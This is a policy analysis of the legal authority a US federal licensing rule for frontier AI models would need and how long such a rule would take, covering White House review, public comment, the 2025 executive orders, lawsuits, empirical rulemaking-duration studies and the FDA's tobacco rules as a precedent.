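# How long a US federal AI licensing rule would take, and the legal authority it would need

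## How a federal rule is made, reviewed and challenged

A licensing rule forbids an activity unless the government has approved it. The United States already regulates new drugs and nuclear reactors this way. Proposals to license AI would require developers to get federal approval before training or releasing a frontier model. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and bills often define them by the computing power used to train them (more than 10^26 operations, for example). By contrast, the frontier-model security frameworks in President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 are voluntary, according to *Trump Administration*, a tracker from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

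If the government decided today, in December 2026, to require licenses, no statute would fix the total lead time, which runs from that decision until the rule binds and the government can enforce it. For a rule of this size, the formal waiting periods come to about ten months if they run in full and one after another, or a year with the usual extensions. The lead time also depends heavily on how long the agency takes to draft the rule and answer public comments, which add to those periods and have no general legal time limit. A court can also suspend the rule once the agency has published it.

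### Authority, drafting and the first White House review

A hypothetical licensing rule from the Commerce Department would have to start with a statute, since an agency has only the powers that Congress has given it. Under section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs most federal rulemaking, the notice of a proposed rule must cite the legal authority behind it (National Archives, *Administrative Procedure Act*). A vague citation is riskier than it used to be, for two reasons that Susan Dudley, a former head of the White House's regulatory review office, gives in The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026). First, under the major questions doctrine, agencies need clear congressional authorization to regulate on issues of vast economic and political significance. Second, since the Supreme Court's Loper Bright decision of 2024, lower courts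 no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

The department then drafts the text and an economic analysis. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993 and which Dudley describes as still in effect, governs this stage. It assigns review to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office. OIRA reviews only "significant" actions, which include rules that may affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year and rules that raise novel legal or policy issues. A frontier licensing rule would probably do both.

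For a rule above the $100 million threshold, the agency must estimate costs and benefits, compare realistic alternatives and explain why its choice is better. Jeffrey Clark, then OIRA's acting head, told agencies in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) to measure effects against a forecast of the world without the rule, discount future amounts at both 3% and 7%, and add a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty once effects exceed $1 billion. AI licensing is a poor fit for this analysis because much of its benefit would come from preventing accidents or attacks that might never have happened, while its costs (delayed releases, compliance staff) are fairly easy to estimate. The order allows for benefits that are hard to quantify, but the agency must still conclude, with reasons, that they justify the costs.

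Once the package is complete, an OIRA desk officer circulates it to other agencies, White House policy councils and legal offices. Their staff check it against the statute, the analysis and the President's priorities. *Executive Order #12866* (ASPE) gives OIRA 90 calendar days for the review. The budget director can extend that once, by up to 30 days, and the agency head can request a further extension, which the order does not limit. OIRA can clear the draft, with or without changes, or return it for reconsideration with a written explanation. The agency can also withdraw it. If OIRA and the agency cannot settle a dispute, it goes to the President or Vice President.

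These limits are hard to enforce. An agency may not publish until OIRA finishes or the period runs out, so in theory Commerce could publish on day 91 if OIRA had neither extended its review nor returned the draft. The secretary is unlikely to try it, because the President can dismiss the secretary. Outsiders can't enforce the deadline either, because the order creates no rights that anyone can take to court. OIRA's public docket, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, listed 187 pending items in early December 2026, and at least 17 of them had been there for more than 90 days. One, a reconsideration of the consumer finance bureau's rule on personal financial data, had arrived on August 4, 122 days before the newest entry.

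### Comments, the final rule and its effective date

After clearance, the department publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and takes comments. The Administrative Procedure Act guarantees a chance to comment in writing but doesn't set a number of days. Executive Order 12866 sets the usual standard, which is at least 60 days in most cases, though agencies sometimes allow 30.

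Staff then read the comments, revise the rule and write an explanation to accompany it. The statute requires only a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose, but courts have read this to require much more, including a response to every significant comment. Courts also require the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so that the public has had a fair chance to comment on what the agency adopts. That requirement could cause delays in a fast-moving field. If Commerce proposed a threshold based on training compute and decided a year later that a test of dangerous capabilities would work better, it might have to publish a new proposal and take comments again, unless the original proposal had mentioned that alternative.

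The final rule goes back to OIRA for a second review, which is shortened to 45 days if OIRA has already seen the information and the facts have not materially changed. An AI rule could easily fail to qualify, because the technology changes so much in the year or so between a proposal and a final rule.

Once the final rule is published, Section 553 requires a wait of at least 30 days before it takes effect. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lengthens this to 60 days for a "major" rule, broadly one with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. The 60 days include the 30-day period and run from publication or from the day Congress receives the agency's report on the rule, whichever is later. Congress can meanwhile pass a joint resolution disapproving the rule. The resolution needs only a simple majority in the Senate, with no filibuster, but it also needs the President's signature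 or enough votes to override a veto. It is therefore useful mainly against rules issued late in a previous administration, which a new Congress gets a fresh period to review. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Plan needs a regulatory plan* counts 42 rules overturned out of more than 109,000 issued since 1996. Disapproval is rare, but it bars the agency from reissuing the rule in substantially the same form unless a later law authorizes it.

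| Step for a major rule | Shortest lawful wait | Clocks run in full |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and economic analysis | no limit | no limit |
| OIRA review of the proposal | none, if OIRA waives review | 90 days, or 120 with the director's extension |
| Public comment | no fixed minimum; say 30 days | 60 days (the norm, not a maximum) |
| Answering comments, revising | no limit | no limit |
| OIRA review of the final rule | none, if OIRA waives review | 90 days, or 120 with the director's extension |
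| Publication to effective date | 60 days | 60 days |
| Total of the steps with a clock | about 90 days | 300 to 360 days |

The left-hand total is lawful, but it assumes a White House that wants the rule badly enough to waive its own review twice.

### Rules without a proposal

An agency in a hurry can try to skip the proposal. Section 553 allows this when the agency finds "good cause" that notice and comment are "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest," and states its reasons in the rule. The same kind of finding can remove the 30-day wait and, under the Congressional Review Act, the 60-day wait. Agencies routinely, though on a small scale, use the exception to issue interim final rules, which take effect first and are open to comment afterwards. Leahey (2026), in *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed*, counted eight interim final rules and 28 temporary rules in September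 2026, a month with 216 final rules overall.

Courts read the good-cause exception to notice and comment narrowly. In Mack Trucks v. EPA (2012), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down an interim final rule that let an engine maker keep selling engines that failed an emissions standard if it paid penalties, because one company's commercial trouble was not an emergency. The Supreme Court was more receptive in Biden v. Missouri (2022), where health officials had required staff at federally funded hospitals to be vaccinated and argued that delay into the winter would cost lives. A licensing rule that followed a serious AI incident, or specific evidence of an imminent one, would resemble the vaccine case. A general argument that AI moves too fast for notice and comment would probably fail, since the agency could have started earlier and the same argument could be made about any new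 technology.

Rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function are exempt from section 553, so the agency doesn't have to take public comments or wait 30 days before the rule takes effect. The matching exemption from OIRA review is narrower, because Executive Order 12866 does not exempt rules on the import or export of non-defense goods and services. The December docket, for example, includes an export-control rule from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security on equipment for separating lithium isotopes, which had been with OIRA since September 14. A control on sending model weights abroad could plausibly follow the same path, but a license requirement for training a model within the United States would be much harder to classify as foreign affairs.

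### The executive orders of 2025

Until 2025, Congress or a President could have kept AI licensing out of White House review by assigning it to an independent commission, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Executive Order 12866 originally exempted such bodies. Executive Order 14215 of February 18, 2025 ended the exemption. It requires "so-called independent agencies" to submit all significant proposed and final rules to OIRA before publication (Federal Register, 2025). Full compliance was due by April 21, 2025. The main exception covers the Federal Reserve's monetary policy, but not its regulation of banks.

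The order rested on a contested view of presidential power, which the Supreme Court has since largely adopted. DiResta, Genn and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight report that the Court held 6-3 in Trump v. Slaughter, on June 29, 2026, that Congress may not protect FTC commissioners from removal without cause, while a companion case preserved limited protection for Federal Reserve governors. According to the National Law Review, the President can now fire an agency head who refuses OIRA review. Reviews are under way, with entries in the December docket from the FTC, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Federal Communications Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Clark's guidance also covers any similar body that a statute designates as independent, so a new AI commission would be subject to review unless Congress managed to exempt it.

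Executive Order 14192, signed on January 31, 2025, requires an agency that proposes or issues a new regulation to identify at least ten existing ones for repeal and offset the new costs (Federal Register, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). From fiscal year 2026, each agency also works under an annual allowance for regulatory costs. An agency may not issue a rule that is missing from the latest Unified Agenda, the government's published list of planned rules, unless the law requires it or the budget director approves in writing. Because the agenda has appeared irregularly, with no fall 2025 edition, a sudden decision to license AI might well need the director's approval.

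The order exempts some national security rules. *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025) limits the exemption for binding rules to those whose main direct benefit is security and which, OIRA agrees, also qualify for the good cause exception to notice and comment. A licensing rule that goes through ordinary notice and comment would therefore normally not be exempt. A statutory deadline helps more, because when Congress has set an explicit requirement and date, the agency can issue the rule first and identify the required repeals afterwards.

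Both orders still apply, though the second now gets less attention. Trump repeated the ten-for-one commitment in April 2026, but the Competitive Enterprise Institute observes that later White House announcements have played it down. The official *Final Accounting for Fiscal Year 2025 under EO 14192* records 646 deregulatory actions and 5 significant regulatory ones. This count is lopsided because it includes deregulatory actions of every size but only significant regulatory ones. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* counts only significant rules, and lists 59 deregulatory and 28 regulatory in the first half of 2026, about two to one. Agencies can therefore still issue new regulations, but a licensing rule would need a sponsor close to the President. It would also not qualify for the faster review that OIRA introduced in 2025. E&E News' *White House sets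 new deadlines for Trump’s deregulatory agenda* reports limits of 28 days for deregulatory actions and 14 for repealing rules that are unlawful on their face.

### The lawsuit

Anyone "adversely affected or aggrieved" by a rule may sue under the Administrative Procedure Act if they can show a concrete injury. A developer that must apply for a license can easily show one, but a safety group that considers the rule too weak would have a harder time. Cases go to a federal district court by default, and a company can generally file where it has its headquarters, which gives challengers some choice of judge. Many regulatory statutes instead send cases straight to a court of appeals and set a short filing deadline, often 60 days.

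Where no special deadline applies, a plaintiff has six years to challenge a rule, and in 2024 the Supreme Court changed when those years begin. Corner Post, a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018, wanted to challenge a 2011 Federal Reserve rule on debit card fees. The government argued that the deadline had passed in 2017, before the business existed. The Court ruled 6-3 for the truck stop, holding that the six years start when the rule first injures the plaintiff. Justice Jackson warned in dissent of a flood of suits against settled rules. The majority pointed out that companies could already challenge an old rule when an agency enforced it against them. A startup founded in 2034 could therefore challenge an AI licensing rule from 2028, unless Congress had put a shorter deadline in the licensing statute.

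Large companies tend to sue soon after a rule is published and ask for a stay, a court order that suspends the rule while the case proceeds. Judges consider whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, and how a stay would affect others and the public. A stay can delay a rule by years even if the agency eventually wins. If the challenger wins, the usual remedy is vacatur, an order that sets the rule aside, normally for everyone. The Supreme Court restricted nationwide injunctions in Trump v. CASA (2025) but expressly left open whether the Administrative Procedure Act authorizes vacatur. Courts sometimes send a defective rule back to the agency for repair without vacating it, which leaves the rule in force.

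Challengers usually make one or more of three arguments, and how much time the agency loses depends on which succeeds. The first is that Congress never gave the agency the power to make the rule. If a court agrees, redrafting the rule won't help and the government needs a new statute. The second is that the agency skipped a required step, such as taking comments, without good cause. The agency can go back and complete that step, which takes months or more. The third is that the agency reasoned badly, which the Act calls "arbitrary" or "capricious" action. If that argument succeeds, the agency may still reach the same result again if it can justify it.

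The leading case on how an agency must justify its decisions is Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983). In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had scrapped a requirement that new cars have either airbags or automatic seatbelts, because manufacturers planned to install belts that passengers could detach. The Supreme Court found the decision arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags instead and had given no reason for ignoring that option. Since then, agencies have had to examine the relevant data, consider the important aspects of a problem and connect the evidence to their choice.

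In Ohio v. EPA (2024), the Supreme Court voted 5-4 to suspend a federal rule because the agency had probably not given a reasoned answer to one objection raised in the comments. The Environmental Protection Agency had written a single plan to cut ozone-forming pollution in 23 upwind states, using a shared estimate of which controls were cost-effective. Commenters asked what would happen to that estimate if some states dropped out. By the time the case reached the Court, litigation had removed about half of them. Justice Barrett, in dissent, thought the objection had barely appeared in the comments and that the agency's method did not depend on the number of states.

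An AI licensing rule would attract many objections of that kind. Commenters would ask why the threshold is 10^26 operations and not 10^25, and what happens when a more efficient method produces the same capability below it or when developers move training abroad. They would also ask whether the estimated benefits hold if a court exempts open-weight models. Courts judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave when it issued it, and government lawyers cannot supply better ones later. Before publishing the final rule, Commerce would therefore have to find and answer any comment, among perhaps thousands, that might lead a court to overturn it.

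## How long rulemaking, White House review and lawsuits usually take

A significant federal rule typically takes 12 to 18 months to go from proposal to final text. The work before the proposal often takes even longer, so an agency starting from nothing can expect to spend three or four years, and a lawsuit can add another year or more. Legal waiting periods account for only about a year of this, even with the usual extensions. Agencies spend most of the remaining time on drafting, economic analysis and answering comments.

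Published averages for how long rulemaking takes range from about one year to more than four, mostly because researchers measure from different starting points and include different rules.

### Counting from the proposal

The lowest figures come from researchers who start counting when an agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register. Jason and Susan Yackee of the University of Wisconsin measured rules across the government this way, using the twice-yearly Unified Agenda of planned rules. They found a median of 12 months and a mean of 18, according to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Rulemaking Process Really a Quagmire?* Rules that went through White House review were not much slower. Agencies finished half of them within a year and about three-quarters within 30 months. Roughly one rule in ten took more than three years.

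In a letter to the White House budget office, law professors Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell used the same agenda's data for 1983 to 2008 to calculate a mean of 453 days from proposal to final rule. From 1995, when the agenda began identifying significant rules, those rules averaged 503 days and routine ones 385. Independent commissions were quicker (354 days) than cabinet departments (413) or free-standing executive agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (484).

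The Commerce Department, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and would be a natural home for AI licensing, had the shortest average of any cabinet department, at 175 days. The Labor Department averaged 599 days and the Justice Department 642. An AI rule from Commerce would probably take longer than the department's average. Commerce includes the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which writes many rules and finishes them in a median of three months, according to the Yackees' figures, and its fishing rules probably pull the average down.

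Johnson (2008) found in *Ossification's Demise* that Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules completed between 2001 and 2005 generally took one and a half to two years from proposal. Most of those rules were routine. Johnson reports that fewer than 4% were significant enough to trigger White House review, and fewer than 1% were "economically significant", the category for rules above the $100 million threshold. An AI licensing rule would probably be economically significant.

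### Counting from the first agenda entry

Other researchers count from when a rule first appears in the Unified Agenda, which is usually some time before the proposal. Sam Batkins of the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, used this method on 361 major rules that agencies completed between 2006 and 2014. *Does Extending a Comment Period Equal Regulatory Delay?*, Batkins's article in The Regulatory Review, compares the 88 rules with extended comment periods to all the others. The median time was 795 days for rules with an extension and 351 days for those without.

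An extension usually adds only 30 to 60 days, so it can't explain the 444-day gap. Batkins treats extensions as a symptom of delay, because agencies tend to grant them for expensive or controversial rules. AI developers and safety groups would very likely ask for more time to comment on a licensing rule, so the 795-day figure is more relevant.

*Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016), by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that favors stronger regulation, gives higher numbers. It analyzed more than 20 years of agenda data and found that economically significant rules took 2.4 years on average. The average was 3.4 years for those completed in 2015 and 3.8 years for those completed in the first half of 2016. It was 4.4 years when the agency had first published an advance notice, an optional request for information before it has a proposal. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking*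 (2016) points out that this doesn't show that advance notices cause delay, since agencies may use them mainly for rules that are already complicated or contentious.

Batkins and Public Citizen used the same source and studied similar rules, but their results differ a lot, partly because Batkins reports medians and Public Citizen reports means. A few very slow rules can raise a mean well above the median. Among Batkins's rules with extended comment periods, for example, the mean was 1,133 days, almost a year more than the median. The slowest rule in the sample took over 16 years.

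Another reason is the treatment of rules that agencies issued before listing them in the agenda. These are often interim final rules, and this method gives them negative durations. Excluding them makes little difference to a median but can change a mean much more. In a similar count, the Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification?* gives a median of 401 days for all rules and 440 without them. The American Action Forum, criticizing Public Citizen's method, notes that the average for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rises from 197 days to 376 without them. It makes sense to exclude these rules when estimating how long a licensing rule would take, unless the agency also plans to skip the proposal.

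### Counting from the start of work

The longest averages include the time before a rule appears in any public document. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covered 16 major or otherwise significant rules published between January 2006 and May 2008. GAO selected them at random, four each from the Department of Transportation, the EPA, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It asked the agencies when they had started each rule and measured the time from that date to final publication.

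The 16 rules took just over four years on average. The SEC's averaged just over one year, Transportation's just over three, the EPA's five and a half and the FDA's seven. For most of the 16, the agency spent at least as long developing the proposal as it did finishing the rule.

The length of a rulemaking depends on whether it is measured from the proposal or from when the agency began work. The FDA's Physician Labeling rule took nearly 5 years from proposal to final rule, but 13 years from when the FDA began work. The SEC's rule on mutual fund data reporting was the fastest from proposal to final rule, at about six months, but took slightly more than a year in total.

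GAO's sample is small, and GAO warns that it does not represent all agencies or rules. The starting dates are the agencies' best estimates and may be too late, because staff sometimes worked on an issue for years before the official start. Two of the EPA's drinking water rules, for instance, grew out of an expert panel that had met years before the proposals. The EPA spent more than $13 million on panels, meetings, travel and analysis for a group of seven rules that included those two. An agency new to frontier AI would have to do much of this groundwork from scratch, although it could draw on the center's experience of testing models.

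How long an agency takes to draft a rule also depends on how broadly Congress delegates authority. Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee measured the time from a new grant of authority to the first draft rule at the Interior Department. They report in The Regulatory Review that the median was just over a year when the statute delegated narrow authority and many years when the delegation was broad. This could be because a broad delegation leaves the agency more to work out for itself. For example, a statute that defines a frontier model and lists the tests a developer must pass leaves less to decide than one that requires the secretary to license dangerous AI.

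All these averages cover only rules that agencies finished. In Gersen and O'Connell's figures, rules proposed in 2007 and 2008 look much faster than earlier ones, but only because the data end in 2008, when the slow ones were still in progress. Agencies also abandon some proposals altogether, and a controversial licensing rule is more likely than most to go unfinished.

### Has procedure slowed rulemaking?

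Many administrative law scholars believe that rulemaking has become "ossified", a term that Thomas McGarity popularized in 1992. They argue that courts, presidents and Congress have added so many requirements since the mid-1970s that agencies take far too long to regulate, or avoid making rules altogether. McGarity's examples included the Federal Trade Commission, which took one to two years to turn a proposal into a final rule in the 1960s and later took about five.

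In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee studied every notice-and-comment rule that the Interior Department proposed between 1950 and 1990. The department finished about 80% of the rules it proposed up to 1975 within 200 days of the proposal and 90% within a year. For rules proposed after 1975, it finished only 40% within 200 days and 65% within a year, and took about two years to reach 90%.

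Rulemaking slowed down, but Yackee and Yackee doubt that it became too slow. Only 17 rules, fewer than 1%, took five years or more. The department produced over 50% more rules a year than before, and the share of proposals it completed barely changed, from 89% to 88%. The public also got better explanations. Final rules from the National Park Service grew from an average of 849 words to 4,014, partly because the agency now had to answer comments properly.

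Some earlier research had similar findings. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a 1992 analysis in which Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong examined 150 EPA rules and found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took. Johnson likewise found that the EPA took about as long to finish rules that went through White House review as rules that did not.

Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, replied that the Yackees had misunderstood the theory. He admired their scholarship but rejected their conclusion, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*. Pierce thinks the real concern is with high-stakes, controversial rules, and that an average across everything the Interior Department does would hide a problem with those.

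The case against ossification has two other weaknesses. Counting from the proposal misses any extra work the new requirements create before then, as the Yackees and Johnson both acknowledge. If agencies respond to these burdens by not proposing their most contentious rules, the rules they do propose will look quick. Johnson raises this possibility for the EPA, and the Yackees could not rule it out for Interior.

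I think the two sides are mostly describing different rules.

Contentious rules often stall, though ordinary ones do not. A licensing rule for frontier models would be new, expensive and certain to attract opposition, so Pierce's concern is more relevant to it than the Yackees' averages.

### The presidential calendar

Agencies also speed up and slow down with elections. O'Connell's *Political Cycles of Rulemaking* (2008) found that presidents generally started fewer rules in their first year than in later years, and that agencies generally completed more in an administration's final quarter. Public Citizen's *‘Midnight Rules’ Take Years to Cross the Finish Line* found that rules completed during a transition had taken an average of 3.6 years, compared with 2.8 for others, although critics of these late "midnight rules" suspect haste. Officials were mostly clearing old projects before they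 left, which may also explain part of the rise that Public Citizen saw in 2015 and 2016, at the end of the Obama administration.

An administration can move quickly when it wants to. The Energy Department proposed an efficiency standard for washing machines on October 5, 2000, and published the final rule 99 days later, on January 12, 2001, just before President Clinton left office. But the department had been working on the standard for some time before the proposal.

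President Trump's term ends in January 2029, about 25 months from now. A licensing rule that entered the agenda today and took 2.4 years, Public Citizen's average, would be finished about four months after that, so the next administration could drop it. GAO notes that since 1981, every new administration that brought a change of party has told agencies to delay rules left over from the previous one.

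### White House review

OIRA reviews usually take less than the 90 days that the executive order allows. Curtis Copeland studied review times for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. The average did not exceed 62 days between 1994 and 2011 but rose to 79 days in 2012, according to The Regulatory Review's *ACUS Examines Time it Takes the White House to Review Rules* (2013). The Center for Progressive Reform, quoting the same research, gives an average of 140 days for the first half of 2013.

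These averages each cover a single review, and a licensing rule would normally need two. They also include significant rules of every size. For economically significant proposals in 2007, Gersen and O'Connell found an average of 71 days between arrival at OIRA and publication, ranging from 6 to 292 days. Official review times can understate OIRA's involvement because its staff sometimes discuss a draft with the agency before the agency formally submits it.

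*The Courts, the Calendar, and the Cost of Trump's Regulatory Ambition*, an analysis by the policy research firm Capstone, found that average and median times for all White House reviews in 2025 were slightly shorter than in President Biden's first year. Capstone adds that reviews tend to be much faster in an administration's first year, so the 2025 times are not a safe guide to 2027 or 2028.

The best available evidence for 2026 is OIRA's docket, where at least 9% of the reviews pending in early December had already passed 90 days. This figure can overstate the share of all reviews that run late, because a few very old items can sit on the docket for months while quick reviews come and go. It can also understate that share, because some of the newer items will pass 90 days later.

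The Cato Institute found that rules were published in the Federal Register an average of just under 17 days after OIRA approved them. The EPA's average was 46 days, the longest of any agency in the sample.

### Statutory deadlines

Congress can try to speed up rulemaking by writing a deadline into the statute, but agencies miss about half of these deadlines. *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley 2015) covers over 4,320 deadlines from 1995 to 2014, nearly 2,700 of them with usable compliance data. Agencies met between 46% and 51%, depending on which types of deadline Atherley included. These figures are generous, because an agency could meet a deadline for a final rule by issuing an interim one.

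Agencies often miss statutory deadlines by a wide margin. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) cites an average gap between deadline and completion of 386 days, and 508 days for significant actions. It also cites a GAO finding that the EPA was late on 256 of the 338 actions that the Clean Air Act required by a set date.

Agencies miss deadlines partly because Congress sets them too short. Atherley found that a surprising number of deadlines require action within two years, while agencies typically need one to two years just to finalize a rule they have already proposed. Enforcement is also weak. Courts weigh several factors before ordering a late agency to act, and members of Congress generally can't sue. Outsiders can sue if the delay harms them, and agencies comply more often once a judge sets the date, meeting nearly 80% of court-imposed deadlines. A statutory deadline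 may therefore speed up a rule mainly by giving someone grounds to sue, though a lawsuit also takes time.

Deadlines make rulemaking faster, but not by much. In Gersen and O'Connell's figures, significant rules with a deadline took 487 days from proposal to final rule, compared with 508 days for those without. Routine rules with a deadline were 84 days faster. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) reached the same general conclusion. It also found that agencies facing deadlines were more likely to use interim final rules, which skip the proposal stage, and this may explain some of the extra speed.

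These comparisons could underestimate how much deadlines speed up rulemaking. Congress tends to set deadlines for more important rules, which would take longer anyway. Counting from the proposal also misses what may be a deadline's main benefit, which is getting the agency to start. Officials told GAO that rules with deadlines can move ahead of others, which then have to wait. Atherley also cites research linking deadlines to weaker economic analysis, which makes a rule easier to challenge in court.

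Wu proposes rewarding agencies for punctuality instead of punishing them for delay. Congress would limit judicial review of rules that agencies issue on time. This could save an AI regulator a good deal of work defending its rule, but it would remove a check on bad decisions. Wu accepts that the approach may never suit cases where Congress and the agency want very different things.

### Lawsuits

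Johnson found that opponents sued over 75% of the EPA's economically significant rules from 2001 to 2005. An earlier study by Cary Coglianese, which Johnson cites, put the share at 35% for significant EPA rules and 26% for all EPA rules. The 75% figure is the better guide to a licensing rule because it covers only the rules with the most money at stake.

According to Johnson, most studies found that courts invalidated 30% to 40% of the rules they reviewed. In 183 appeals court decisions, judges accepted the EPA's reading of the law 64% of the time. In another set of 93 environmental cases, they upheld the EPA 69% of the time. Opponents challenged 75% of economically significant rules. If courts invalidated the challenged rules at the same rate, they would have struck down between a fifth and a third of all economically significant rules.

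All of these studies cover rules and cases from before the 2024 Loper Bright decision, which ended courts' deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. A rule that depends on a debatable reading of an old law therefore probably faces worse odds in court today. Rushing may also hurt a rule's odds, since *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review* (Carrigan and Mills, 2019) found that rules agencies finished faster appeared more likely to be overturned when challenged.

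The length of a lawsuit is harder to estimate. An appeal in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to rules, typically takes around a year, but that figure also covers many other kinds of case. Medians for district courts are even less useful, because they include many cases that settle or that judges dismiss early.

Individual cases give a better sense of the range, though the two here were unusually urgent. The vaccine rule in Biden v. Missouri moved fastest. Health officials published it on November 5, 2021, a district judge blocked it in ten states 24 days later, and the Supreme Court let it take effect on January 13, 2022. In Mack Trucks v. EPA, the D.C. Circuit struck down the January 2012 interim rule on engine penalties that June.

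Ohio v. EPA is closer to what a large licensing rule might face. The EPA published its ozone plan in June 2023, and the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it that September. The Supreme Court suspended it in June 2024, about a year after publication, but no court had yet finally decided whether the plan was lawful.

Corner Post's challenge to the debit card rule shows how long a case can last when it starts in a district court and reaches the Supreme Court. Two trade groups sued in April 2021, and Corner Post joined them that summer. The district court dismissed the case in March 2022, and the appeals court agreed in December. The Supreme Court reversed in July 2024, but decided only that the suit was not too late. The district court decided against the rule itself in August 2025, more than four years after the case began, and put its decision on hold pending another appeal.

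Full Supreme Court review usually adds a year or more. The losing side has 90 days to ask the Court to take the case, and the justices then need time to decide whether to hear it, receive written arguments, hold a hearing and write an opinion. The Supreme Court ruled 13 months after the appeals court in the State Farm case on airbags, and about 18 months after it in Corner Post.

### Durations by stage

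The rulemaking rows below draw on the studies above. The middle figure for work before the proposal is GAO's four-year average minus the typical time from proposal to final rule. The court rows are rougher estimates based on the individual cases above. By the middle figures, an agency would need about four years to publish a final rule and about five to get an appeals court decision.

| Stage | Low | Middle | High |
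|---|---|---|---|
| Start of work to proposal | 6 months | about 2½ years | 8 years |
| Proposal to final rule | 3 months | 16 months | 5 years |
| Each OIRA review (included in the rows above) | 6 days | 71 days | 292 days |
| Start of challenge to first court ruling | under 1 month | 4 months | 11 months |
| Start of challenge to appeals court decision | 4 months | about 1 year | 20 months |
| Appeals court decision to Supreme Court decision | 9 months | 13 months | 18 months |

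## Tobacco: the same agency before and after Congress gave it authority

The FDA has twice tried to extend federal control over tobacco by regulation. In 1996 it relied on a general 1938 statute on drugs and medical devices, and the Supreme Court struck the rule down. In 2016 it relied on a statute Congress had written for the purpose, and the courts upheld most of the rule. The 2016 rule resembles AI licensing because it brought e-cigarettes under a requirement that manufacturers get FDA approval before selling a new product.

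### The 1996 rule

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a drug to include articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body," and it defines devices in similar terms. On August 11, 1995, the FDA proposed to apply these definitions to cigarettes and smokeless tobacco. It argued that nicotine is a drug because it causes addiction, changes mood and controls weight. It also argued that manufacturers must intend these effects, since they are widely known, consumers buy tobacco to get them and companies design cigarettes to deliver them. The FDA concluded that a cigarette was a device for delivering a drug and that it could therefore restrict how companies sold cigarettes.

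The restrictions were fairly mild. Adults could still buy cigarettes, but shops could not sell to anyone under 18 and had to check the identification of buyers under 27. The rule also banned free samples, most vending machines, outdoor advertising within 1,000 feet of a playground or school, and brand sponsorship of sports and concerts.

The FDA received more than 700,000 comments but published the final rule on August 28, 1996, twelve and a half months after the proposal. That is near the fast end of the usual range for a significant rule. The FDA has since repeated Congress's description of the rulemaking as the longest in the agency's history, but "longest" must refer to the size of the record.

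Tobacco companies, retailers and advertisers sued in North Carolina in 1995, before the rule was final. In April 1997 the district judge held that the FDA could regulate tobacco but not restrict its advertising. The judge suspended most of the remaining provisions during the appeal, leaving only the ban on sales to minors in force. In August 1998 the Fourth Circuit appeals court held that the FDA had no authority over tobacco. The Supreme Court agreed 5–4 on March 21, 2000, according to the O'Connor Institute's *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp*.

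### Why the FDA lost

In the majority opinion, reprinted in LSU Law Center's *Reading a case closely*, Justice O'Connor did not dispute that nicotine affects the body. She also assumed, for the sake of argument, that manufacturers could "intend" those effects without advertising them. The FDA lost because of the other consequences of applying the 1938 Act to tobacco.

The majority first reasoned that the Act, if it covered cigarettes, would force the FDA to ban them. Under the Act, any drug or device that stays on the market must be safe for its intended use. The FDA had found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year and was "unsafe" and "dangerous." Given those findings, cigarettes would count as misbranded because no directions on a label could make them safe. The agency would also have to put them in the strictest class of devices, which need approval before sale, and it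 could never approve them. But Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965 that all assumed cigarettes would stay on sale.

The FDA answered that a ban would leave millions of addicted smokers in withdrawal and create a black market in even more dangerous cigarettes, so keeping tobacco legal was safer. The majority replied that the test under the Act is whether a product's benefits to its user outweigh its risks, not whether one government policy would cause less harm than another.

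An agency that tried to license AI under a general product-safety law could run into the same problem. The more evidence it gathered that frontier models might cause a catastrophe, the more easily a developer could argue that the old law, if it applied at all, would require a ban that Congress never considered.

The majority concluded that Congress, through the six later laws, had in effect ratified the FDA's old position. The FDA and its predecessor had said since 1914 that they had no power over tobacco unless the seller made medical claims for it, and Congress knew this when it passed laws on warning labels, broadcast advertising and sales to minors. Congress also kept other agencies from regulating tobacco. In 1976, after a district court found that the Consumer Product Safety Commission could regulate cigarettes, Congress removed that power before the commission could use it. The majority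 said it was not relying on the many failed bills that would have given the FDA authority, so opponents of an AI licensing rule need more than a list of failed bills.

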